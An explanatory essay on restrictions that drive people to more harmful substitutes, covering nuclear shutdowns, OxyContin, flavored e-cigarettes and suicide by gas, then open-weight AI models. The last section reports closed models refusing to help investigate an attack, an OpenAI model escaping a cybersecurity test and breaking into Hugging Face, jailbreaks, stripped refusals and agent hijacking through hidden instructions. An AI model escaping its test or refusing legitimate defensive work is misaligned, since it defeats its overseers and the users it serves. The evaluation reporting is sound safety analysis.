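Without the reactors, Japan was short of power on hot afternoons, so the government asked people to use less. It set targets for cutting use by up to 15 percent from July to September, depending on the region, and recommended setting air conditioners to 28°C or using a fan instead. None of this was mandatory, but people complied. In a 2011 survey in the Tokyo area, 95 percent of respondents knew about the campaign and 71 percent had turned up the temperature on their air conditioners.

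He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, compared prefectures with higher and lower electricity-saving targets. In 2011 only three regions had a target, and Okinawa, which had no reactors, was not one of them. Almost all regions had one in 2012. Where the target was 10 percentage points higher, summer electricity use fell by about 8 percentage points more. Very hot days also became deadlier in places with higher targets. After allowing for delayed deaths and for people who would have died soon anyway, they estimate that the energy-saving campaigns led to about 7,710 premature deaths a year. According to the news site Context, the estimate covers 2011 to 2015, and most of those who died were over 65.

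This is about seven times the yearly toll implied by Neidell and colleagues' national figure, and the deaths occurred in the opposite season. The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the studies measured different things. Neidell and colleagues measured only the effect of prices, and their method deliberately removes other differences between cities from year to year, including local campaigns. He and Tanaka measured the whole effect of the drive to save energy. They calculate that prices explain only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use, because the government let prices rise by 5 or 6 percent a year. Adding the two tolls together could count some deaths twice, since some of the saving that He and Tanaka measured was a response to prices.

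The 7,710 deaths resulted both from closing the reactors quickly and from then asking households, including elderly people, to make up part of the shortage. Japan would not have needed the campaigns if its reactors had kept running. The campaigns were meant to prevent blackouts, which would also have been dangerous, but Japan could have dealt with the shortage in another way. He told Context that when drought has cut hydropower in China, officials have restricted factories and left households alone.

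### The Tennessee Valley in 1985

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected reactors much more strictly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Between 1981 and 1984, its inspectors found 652 violations at Browns Ferry, a plant belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. The TVA stopped all three reactors there in March 1985. In August it stopped its two reactors at Sequoyah, after a contractor found that operators could not be sure of shutting them down safely in an accident. Sequoyah stayed closed until late 1988, and Browns Ferry for about five years.

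In the working paper *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, Severnini (2014) studied the 18 months before and after the shutdown. *Nature Energy* published a revised version in 2017. The reactors had been producing about 1.8 terawatt-hours a month, and Severnini's estimates are consistent with coal replacing all of it, a diversion share of 100 percent. The TVA also had 15 large dams, but a severe drought cut their output by more than a quarter in 1985. The shutdown had little of the price effect later seen in Japan, because coal was getting cheaper and the TVA kept its rates almost flat.

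The Paradise coal plant in Kentucky replaced about a quarter of the lost nuclear output by itself, while a few other coal plants hardly changed their output. Severnini used these other plants for comparison. Near Paradise, the concentration of airborne particles rose from the 40s to the 50s of micrograms per cubic meter, and babies born after the shutdown were on average 134 grams lighter than the comparison predicted, or about 4 percent of the pre-shutdown average of 3,267 grams. (The 5.4 percent in Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns* probably comes from a calculation with logarithms, which is more affected by very small babies.) Pregnancies also ended about four days earlier. About two-thirds of the weight difference remained after Severnini allowed for this, so the babies had also grown more slowly.

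Particle pollution rose by a similar amount near the Cumberland plant in Tennessee, but from a lower starting point, and birth weights there did not fall measurably. Severnini suggests that particles harm babies only above a threshold of about 50 micrograms. That could be right, but the evidence is weak. The whole effect comes from one plant, and other events in its county during those months could account for part of it, although Severnini adjusted for local incomes and the mothers' characteristics. The effect per microgram is also at least twice as large as epidemiological studies have found. Severnini told Science News, in *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*, that the size of the difference was "really, really surprising".

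The shift to coal is the more reliable result. It agrees with the TVA's annual report for 1985, which shows that coal plants produced about 74 terawatt-hours instead of the budgeted 65.

### San Onofre in 2012

The San Onofre plant, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego, produced about 16 terawatt-hours a year, or 8 percent of California's electricity. On January 31, 2012, operators found a small leak in a steam generator at one of its two reactors and shut that reactor down. The other was already off for refueling, and neither ever ran again. Like the German closures of March 2011, this shutdown comes close to a natural experiment, because it was caused by a leak rather than by low profits.

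Davis and Hausman (2016), in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure*, found that gas plants within California replaced most of the output lost when the San Onofre nuclear plant closed. They used how each plant in the state had responded to changes in demand before the closure to predict which plants would run more afterward, then compared the prediction with what happened.

In the first year, closing San Onofre raised the cost of generation at other plants by $350 million, about 13 percent of the state's total. It also added 9 million tons of carbon dioxide, which Davis and Hausman value at almost $320 million. The closure saved the plant's owners roughly $350 million a year in operations and maintenance, so they about broke even, but the added carbon made it a net loss for society.

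At Our World in Data's average rates, 16 terawatt-hours of gas power would cause about 50 deaths a year. The same amount of coal power would cause nearly 400, and San Onofre would have caused less than one. These rough figures suggest that closing San Onofre backfired too, at least in deaths from pollution and accidents, even though it was replaced by gas, the cleanest fossil fuel.

### Simulating a shutdown of every US reactor

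All the closures so far involved a handful of reactors or happened abroad, so Lyssa Freese and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a simulation to study what would happen if the United States closed its whole fleet. Their model of the power grid calculates which of the country's existing plants would run without nuclear power and what each would emit. A second model calculates how winds and chemical reactions turn those emissions into ozone and fine particles, and the researchers estimate how many people would die from breathing them.

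The published study, which appeared in *Nature Energy* in April 2023, estimated 5,200 extra deaths in a year, according to *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study*, an article from the industry news service World Nuclear News. An earlier preprint, *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality and Climate*, estimated 9,200. The estimate fell by more than 40 percent between the two versions, which shows how much it depends on modeling choices. The preprint also estimated that the extra carbon dioxide from that single year would cause about ten times as many deaths over the rest of the century.

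American reactors produce roughly 800 terawatt-hours a year, so 5,200 deaths would be about 6.5 for each terawatt-hour lost. By the 2019 estimate, the German phase-out caused about 21 deaths per terawatt-hour. The difference must come partly from fuel, because gas makes up much more of the replacement power in the United States, and partly from the fact that more people live downwind of a German plant. The simulated American toll is still more than 200 times the roughly 22 deaths a year that running the reactors would cause at Our World in Data's rate.

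In the preprint's simulation, closing the coal plants at the same time as the nuclear plants greatly reduces the climate damage and somewhat reduces the harm from ozone. But the harm from fine particles gets worse, because the grid relies more on gas and oil plants with high emissions. The model allows only plants that already exist, so it describes a sudden closure better than a gradual one. Announcing the same closures 15 years ahead would give companies time to build cleaner replacements.

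More wind and solar power would reduce the harm from closing nuclear plants but not eliminate it. Freese reports in a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Energy Policy Impacts on Air Quality and Climate*, that air pollution deaths would still rise with the renewable capacity then forecast for 2030. Black Americans would bear a disproportionate share of the harm because they already breathe more pollution from fossil fuel plants than other Americans do.

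### What decides which fuel fills the gap

When a reactor closes suddenly, the replacement power has to come from existing plants with spare capacity. This rules out most clean sources, because wind farms, solar farms and other reactors already produce all they can, and dams depend on rain. By 2014, drought had cut California's hydropower by about as much as the state lost when San Onofre closed. New plants can't help at first because they take too long to build. Severnini limited the Tennessee study to 18 months partly because a coal plant typically took two years to build.

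That usually leaves fossil plants, starting with the cheapest ones that have spare capacity. These plants burned coal in the Tennessee Valley in 1985, where coal made up 55 percent of the TVA's capacity, and gas in California in 2012. Fuel prices can change which plants are cheapest within a few years. The price of natural gas in the United States fell by half between 2007 and 2013, as companies learned to extract it from shale, and some gas plants became cheaper to run than coal plants. In Germany, coal was cheaper during the same period. Closing the same reactor could therefore cause several times as many deaths in one year as in another.

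Transmission limits also affected which plants replaced San Onofre. When demand in California was low, the replacement power came about equally from plants in the north and south, much as Davis and Hausman's method predicted. When demand was high, the lines into Southern California reached capacity, so as much as 75 percent of the replacement power had to come from southern plants, including expensive ones that would normally have stayed off.

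## How often do restrictions on other products have this effect?

Nuclear closures are a poor guide to restrictions in general. People cite them because they backfired, and few products have a readily available substitute that is hundreds of times as deadly. To estimate how often restrictions backfire, someone would have to collect cases without regard to how they turned out.

Criminologists have come closest to measuring how often this happens. Making a crime harder to commit in one place, with better locks or lighting for example, can push offenders to other streets, hours, targets or offenses. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked for such displacement in evaluations of crime-prevention projects. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 had data that allowed a check, and many checked for more than one kind of displacement,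 giving 574 checks in all. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of them. In 27 percent, crime that the project had not targeted also fell.

The 26 percent is the share of results that two reviewers recorded as "consistent with" displacement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. A slight shift counted as much as a large one, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of the prevented crime moved. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare the two, the amount of crime that moved to other places was usually smaller than the amount prevented. A burglary on the next street does about as much harm as the one prevented, so the relative harm is close to 1, and a project backfires only if it creates more crimes elsewhere than it prevents, or more serious ones. That must happen much less often than 26 percent of the time, unless a lot of crime moved to places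 the studies didn't measure.

EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) explains that many offenders give up when an easy target disappears, because much crime depends on a particular opportunity, such as an industrial area that is deserted after closing time. People who are dependent on a drug are less likely to give up.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a pill that releases the opioid painkiller oxycodone over 12 hours. People who crushed the original pill could get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a pill that is hard to crush, without public notice or a change in price. The new pill worked as well for patients who swallowed it as prescribed. Over the next four years, OxyContin misuse fell by about 40 percent, but heroin deaths more than tripled.

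*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares states where many people had misused OxyContin with states where few had. The two groups had nearly the same rate of heroin deaths until a new version of the pill replaced the old one in 2010. Heroin deaths then rose much faster in the states with more misuse. Each percentage-point drop in OxyContin misuse caused by the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The heroin death rate rose by 101 percent between 2010 and 2013, and the researchers calculate that it would have risen by 21 percent without the new pill.

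In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) used a statistical test to estimate when the trend in heroin deaths changed. The most likely month was September 2010, the month after the reformulation. Shipments of oxycodone stopped growing at the same time, but shipments of the seven other opioids that the government tracks showed no similar change.

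Neither team found that the new pill reduced total overdose deaths. Evans and colleagues describe the result as one heroin death for every opioid death prevented, although both teams' estimates of the total are imprecise. In the break-even formula, the diversion share times the relative harm was about 1. Alpert and colleagues point out that deaths alone cannot show whether many people moved to a somewhat deadlier drug or a few moved to a much deadlier one.

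Interviews give a rough idea of the diversion share. Cicero and Ellis (2015), in *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States*, asked 153 people who had misused the original pill what they did next:

- 51 replaced it with other drugs.
- 51 kept misusing OxyContin.
- 46 had not used it enough for the change to matter.
- 5 stopped using drugs.

Of the 37 who gave a usable answer, 26 named heroin as their replacement. So among people who gave up OxyContin, about nine in ten moved to another drug and about 64 percent moved to heroin. At that share, heroin would need to be only 1.6 times as deadly as OxyContin to cancel the benefit. But everyone in the sample had entered drug treatment, so it excludes people who quit without help. The true share is probably lower, which would mean that heroin's relative harm was higher.

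*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) argues that these studies overlooked other pills. It uses federal records of every pain pill sold, which a court ordered released. OxyContin made up only 3 percent of oxycodone pills, or about 20 percent by strength. Zhang and Guth estimate that in metropolitan areas with a lot of OxyContin misuse, generic oxycodone, which people could still crush, replaced 68 percent of the lost OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose in areas where generic oxycodone had been common, whether or not OxyContin had been. When Zhang and Guth left generics out of their analysis, they got the same result as the earlier studies.

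Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) also used shipment records in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, but compared states. They found a shift to Opana ER, another strong slow-release opioid, but not to generic oxycodone. By January 2012, the growth in Opana ER equaled 41 percent of the fall in OxyContin nationally, though only 28 percent in a model with more controls.

The disagreement about generics is unresolved, and *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* (2022) cites research that found the move to heroin began before 2010. Still, it would be a remarkable coincidence if heroin deaths had started rising that same month for some other reason. Some people may also have switched to another pill before heroin, which would help explain why Zhang and Guth found no statistically significant rise in heroin deaths until 2012.

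The long-run effect looks worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) estimates that the new pill raised the overdose death rate by 14 percent in 2013 and more than doubled it by 2017. The 2017 increase was 11.6 deaths per 100,000 people, which would be about 38,000 deaths that year. The main reason is fentanyl, a much stronger opioid that dealers began mixing into heroin and later cocaine. People who had moved to the illegal market in 2010 were using a far more dangerous product a few years later.

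The 2017 figure is much less reliable than the direction of the effect, because Powell and Pacula had to predict what would have happened if nobody had misused OxyContin, even though every state had some misuse.

### Flavored e-cigarettes

Seven US states and more than 375 cities and counties have restricted sales of flavored e-cigarettes, often to reduce vaping by teenagers. Many of the same stores sell cigarettes, which also contain nicotine.

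Friedman, Liber and colleagues matched the restrictions to retail sales in *E-cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (2023). Stores sold 12 more cigarettes for every 0.7-milliliter e-cigarette pod they did not sell because of a restriction. (The figure was 15 in the first draft, according to an abstract quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.) Juul, whose pods were this size, advertised one pod as roughly equal to a pack of 20 cigarettes. If that is right, cigarettes replaced about 60 percent of the nicotine people would have gotten from the unsold pods.

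Survey data give almost the same figure. In *Flavored e-cigarette sales restrictions and young adult tobacco use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024), state restrictions lowered daily vaping among 18- to 29-year-olds by 3.6 percentage points and raised daily smoking by 2.2 points, so the increase in smoking was 61 percent as large as the drop in vaping.

With a diversion share of 60 percent, the restrictions backfire if smoking is more than 1.7 times as harmful as vaping. The Royal College of Physicians, a British medical body, judged in 2016 that the long-term harm of vaping was unlikely to exceed 5 percent of the harm of smoking, which would make smoking at least 20 times as harmful. Some researchers think this is too optimistic because nobody has vaped for 40 years. But even if vaping were five times as harmful as the college's upper estimate, smoking would be four times as harmful as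 vaping, still well above the 1.7 threshold.

The sales data leave out online stores and vape shops, as the trade site Vaping360 notes, so some of the "lost" vaping probably moved there. But that would not explain the extra cigarettes. If vaping fell by less than the data suggest, each pod that people actually gave up corresponds to more than 12 cigarettes.

A better objection is that a few years of sales data cannot capture the benefit to teenagers who never start vaping. *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that restrictions cut frequent or daily vaping among young people by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, but also found signs that some young adults smoked instead. If restrictions spare many teenagers decades of vaping, the long-run effect on health could be better than the sales data suggest.

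Canada's restrictions on flavored vaping products led people both to cigarettes and to other vaping products. *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products* (Davis, Friedman and Pesko, 2026) estimates that cigarette sales rose by 9.6 percent. In gas stations and convenience stores, sales of unflavored and tobacco-flavored vaping products more than doubled, so many customers kept vaping without the restricted flavors.

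### Age checks on pornography sites

Since January 2023, when a Louisiana law took effect, many US states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, one of the largest sites, began checking ages in Louisiana and blocked all visitors in most other states with such laws. Many other sites ignored the laws.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in states with age-verification laws to searches in a weighted mix of other states. The researchers had published their analysis plan in advance. Searches for Pornhub fell 51 percent, while searches for its largest noncompliant rival rose 48 percent. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose 24 percent.

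These percentages do not show what share of Pornhub's lost searches went to the rival, because each is measured from a different starting point. A 48 percent rise would replace almost all the lost searches if the rival began with as many searches as Pornhub, but only about half if it began with half as many. VPN users may not have switched, since a VPN lets them keep using Pornhub, much as some people later evaded bans on AI services.

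Nobody has measured the relative harm. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, said that its traffic in Louisiana had fallen by about 80 percent and that users had moved to sites that often do not moderate their content. That may well be true, but Aylo loses money from these laws and has campaigned against them. The search data also do not distinguish children from adults. If most of the people who switched were adults and many children gave up, the laws could be doing what legislators wanted.

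### The British gas supply

Until the 1960s, British homes used coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. In 1963 it accounted for more than 40 percent of suicides in England and Wales. Over the next decade the gas industry moved to less toxic gas, and then to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. It did so to save money, not to prevent suicide.

Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, describe what happened:

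| | 1963 | 1975 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides by domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 | −2,345 |
| Suicides by other methods | 3,346 | 3,670 | +324 |
| All suicides | 5,714 | 3,693 | −2,021 |

Even if the whole rise in suicides by other methods was substitution, it replaced only 14 percent of the gas suicides. The true share could be lower, because suicide was increasing in most of Europe at the time, so some of those 324 deaths might have happened anyway. A death is equally bad whatever the method, so the relative harm is 1, and the change saved about 2,000 lives a year.

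The totals hide differences between groups. In *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000) reanalyzed the figures and found that a rise in fatal overdoses had offset part of the benefit among women and younger men. Other changes in medicine and society during those 12 years could have affected the numbers, but it is hard to think of one that would have reduced suicides by about a third just as gas suicides disappeared.

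### Comparing the four cases

| Restriction | Share of lost use that moved | Relative harm of the substitute | Effect on total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crush-resistant OxyContin | About 64% to heroin among people in treatment, probably less overall | More than 1.6 if deaths stayed level | No clear change in overdose deaths by 2013, probably a large increase by 2017 |
| Limits on flavored e-cigarettes | About 60% to cigarettes | Perhaps 20, very uncertain | Probably an increase, at least in the short run |
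| Age checks on pornography sites | Unknown, though searches for the main noncompliant site rose 48% | Not measured | Unknown |
| Nontoxic domestic gas | At most about 14% to other methods, judging by the totals | 1 | About 2,000 fewer suicides a year |

The biggest difference between OxyContin and British gas is how long the demand lasts. Clarke and Mayhew argue that suicidal despair is often temporary, so a person without an easy method at hand may survive until it passes. Someone dependent on opioids feels worse with every hour without them. Demand for electricity is just as persistent, which is one reason other power plants replaced so much of the lost nuclear output.

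How easily people can get the substitute also matters. OxyContin is unusually good evidence of this because the same restriction took effect in every state at once. Evans and colleagues divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone use and heroin deaths had been high or low before 2010. After the change, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly in three groups and slightly faster in the fourth, where both had been high. The new pill may therefore have saved lives in places where heroin was hard to find. In the interviews by Cicero and Ellis, 17 of the 26 people who had moved to heroin said it was cheaper and easier to get than other opioids.

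Restricting the substitute as well can push people to something even worse. In February 2012 the maker of Opana ER also introduced a pill that was harder to crush. Sales quickly fell back, but heroin deaths then rose faster in states where Opana ER had been popular. Graham and colleagues recommend steering people toward the least harmful substitutes, such as methadone and buprenorphine, which doctors use to treat opioid addiction. Where flavored e-cigarettes are restricted, banning menthol cigarettes too would not help much, because non-menthol cigarettes made up 71 percent of the extra cigarette sales, according to Reason's *Sales Data Indicate That Restrictions on Flavored Vaping Products Encourage Smoking*.

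Having time to adapt can help, as it does when a power company knows well in advance that a reactor will close. But drug suppliers also adapted to a larger illegal market, by adding fentanyl. A study of OxyContin that ended in 2013 would have missed most of the harm that Powell and Pacula attribute to the reformulated pill.

### Why backfires seem more common than they are

Two of these four restrictions probably backfired, but that does not mean half of all restrictions do. These cases are well known because their results are interesting. Opponents of regulation often cite OxyContin, and criminologists who doubt displacement often cite British gas. Hardly anyone writes about a restriction that worked as expected. When governments banned leaded gasoline, for example, drivers switched almost entirely to unleaded gasoline, which was safer.

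Surprising results can also spread before anyone has checked them properly. In 2021 Abigail Friedman, who also worked on the e-cigarette studies above, reported in *JAMA Pediatrics* that smoking among San Francisco high school students had risen, compared with other districts, after the city banned flavored tobacco. The following year, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *Tobacco Control* that the students had filled in the survey in late 2018, before the city began enforcing the ban. The survey was therefore weak evidence that flavor restrictions increase smoking, though later studies with better data suggest that they do.

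The crime review is less vulnerable to this problem because Guerette and Bowers included every evaluation they could use, whatever its result. It may be biased in the other direction, since a police department might not publish an evaluation of a project that only moved crime to a nearby area. It also covers offenses that people often commit because an opportunity arises. Backfires are probably more common for addictive drugs and electricity, where demand is much more persistent, but I know of no similar review for such products.

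## How much less safe are the AI models that users could turn to?

Researchers can say how much deadlier coal is than nuclear power because they can estimate the deaths from each. No such estimate exists for AI models. The misuse that worries governments most, such as a novice using a model to attack a hospital's computers or grow a dangerous virus, is either rare or has not happened. Estimates of an open-weight model's relative harm therefore rely on tests in which evaluators ask models for dangerous help, then check whether the models provide it and how good it is.

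### Which safeguards survive a download

Companies usually protect a closed model with several safeguards at once, and most of them depend on the company running the model itself.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Leaves dangerous material out of what the model learns from | Still works, unless someone trains the model on that material |
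| Trained refusals | Teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests | Come with the download, but users can remove them |
| Filters | Runs separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them | Disappear, unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |
| Monitoring and bans | Watches for misuse and closes accounts | Disappear when people run the model privately |
| Fixes and withdrawal | Repairs weak points or takes the model offline | Don't affect copies that people already have |

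The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with a model's weights can often easily reverse its trained refusals. Most people would not have to do this themselves, because thousands of versions without refusals are already on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safeguards by training it further for their own purposes, damage that standard tests often fail to detect.

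### Asking GLM-5.2 for dangerous help

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested several Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company released in June 2026. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

CAISI sent 30 clearly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. It then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get around a refusal) and kept the most effective one. With that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and its answers tended to contain less useful detail than they did without it.

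The safeguards did much worse when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose. In ten other tasks, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and told it to build an attack using the flaw. Each task allowed up to 300 messages, and the model never refused. This result matters more than the first, because criminals have no reason to tell a model that they plan to commit a crime. But a security researcher might make the same request to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that refuses also blocks some defensive work.

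GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

The nonprofit SaferAI found an even sharper contrast, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both good and bad uses. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's ten exploit tasks, may not have stated a malicious purpose, which could explain why GLM-5.2 refused none of them despite its refusals in the CAISI test.

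CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no added filters, but tested the American models with the filters the public gets. This comparison is fair for someone who plans to run the model privately, but it may exaggerate the difference for everyone else. Running GLM-5.2 took expensive data-center chips, so most people who switch will probably use a copy hosted by Z.ai or another company, which may add its own filters. (The French developer Mistral has released a small open-weight filter, Shieldstral, for this purpose.) The test understates the difference for a determined attacker, because CAISI did not try versions with the refusals removed.

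### Did the next model have better safeguards?

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but it was more careful with the next version. In August 2026, the company said it would delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive features to vetted security partners.

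*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the stronger safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper was published for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open-weight models are dangerous. Still, independent evaluators had seen much the same in other Chinese models. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it attempted every attack they set despite its safeguards.

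Anthropic's result can't be turned into a relative harm, because a success rate of zero does not give a ratio. If 100 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. In that case, GLM-5.3's safeguards would fail at least 20 times as often as Claude's. With more attempts and no successes, the ratio could be much larger.

### Accidents in ordinary use

Most people who switch models will never ask for anything dangerous. For them, the main risk is an accident, especially when they use the model as an agent that can read files, send email or run programs. In what security researchers call agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user.

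CAISI tested whether models could be hijacked, using a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly available attacks and used whichever worked best against each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had a program search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models.

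So for ordinary office work, the difference in safety between GLM-5.2 and a closed model looks modest. But the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Closed models sometimes do this too, and it is hard to say how much worse GLM-5.3 is without the same test on both.

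### How far behind are open-weight models?

A model without safeguards may still do little damage if it is bad at dangerous tasks. Evaluators often express the capability gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight model does now. The most recent estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

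| Open-weight model | Skill | Evaluator | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | AISI | 6 to 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 |

The lag has stayed under a year, and the table shows no clear trend after early 2026. The evaluators used different tests, so a difference of a month or two between rows means little.

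Six months can still make a big difference, because closed models have been improving so fast. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the strongest closed models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used 41 flaws in the Chrome software and counted how often a model built an attack that let it run any code it liked on the target, the most severe outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. (The evaluators had switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability.)

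In a longer test, the models had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, the best closed models reached step 28.5, Kimi K3 step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker may need only one success. The simulated network was easier to break into than most real ones because it had no defenders and set off no alarms.

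*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the score of zero out of 41 as a sign that the alarm over open-weight models may exceed the threat. That conclusion was reasonable for Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 came out a month later and is much stronger. Models also earn partial credit for weaker attacks on the same Chrome flaws. By that measure, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent at its launch, as eWeek reported. CAISI had measured 57.2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected defenders because it was so good at hacking. The testers may have set up their runs differently, but an open-weight model appears to have nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on this skill in about four months. By then closed models had also improved, and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent.

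Irregular's results also suggest that GLM-5.3 has a real but limited ability to carry out attacks. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the most Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

Low prices make up for part of the capability gap. AISI calculated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help when success depends partly on luck, but not when a step is too hard for the model.

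The lag does give defenders time. Anthropic reports that the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If they fix a flaw before an equally capable open-weight model appears, attackers cannot use that flaw against anyone who has installed the fix.

### The case for open-weight models

In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to analyze some of the malicious code. The models' safeguards had hindered the investigation, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which The Next Web identifies as GLM-5.2.

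Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. The Hugging Face episode does not settle the argument, because Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a large model in the middle of an emergency and few hospitals do.

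Open-weight models also have advantages unrelated to attacks. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines without sending private data to another company. AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot change or discontinue a copy someone else is running, and that some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive hacking find it much harder than defense researchers to get special access to closed models.

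Safeguards on closed models fail too. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could still get around them about half the time with ten attempts. More recently, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which each work on many kinds of dangerous request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google and xAI can at least fix these weaknesses. But someone who leaves Grok for an open-weight model gives up less protection than someone who leaves Claude, so the relative harm depends on which closed service a government restricts.

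The safety gap also depends on the substitute. Özcan and colleagues found large differences between developers' safety practices in 2025, and noted that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. Reflection AI, an American company, described much more safety work in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied its first open-weight model in November. Reflection trained Beam on direct requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look dangerous, and hired outside companies to attack it. In its own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

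One stage of the safety training raised refusals of harmful requests by 8 percent but also made the model about 10 percent less likely to comply with harmless ones. A later stage partly reversed both changes. Reflection also removed pornography and personal data from Beam's training data. It will add filters for particular dangers only in future models, although such filtering would be the hardest safeguard for a user to undo.

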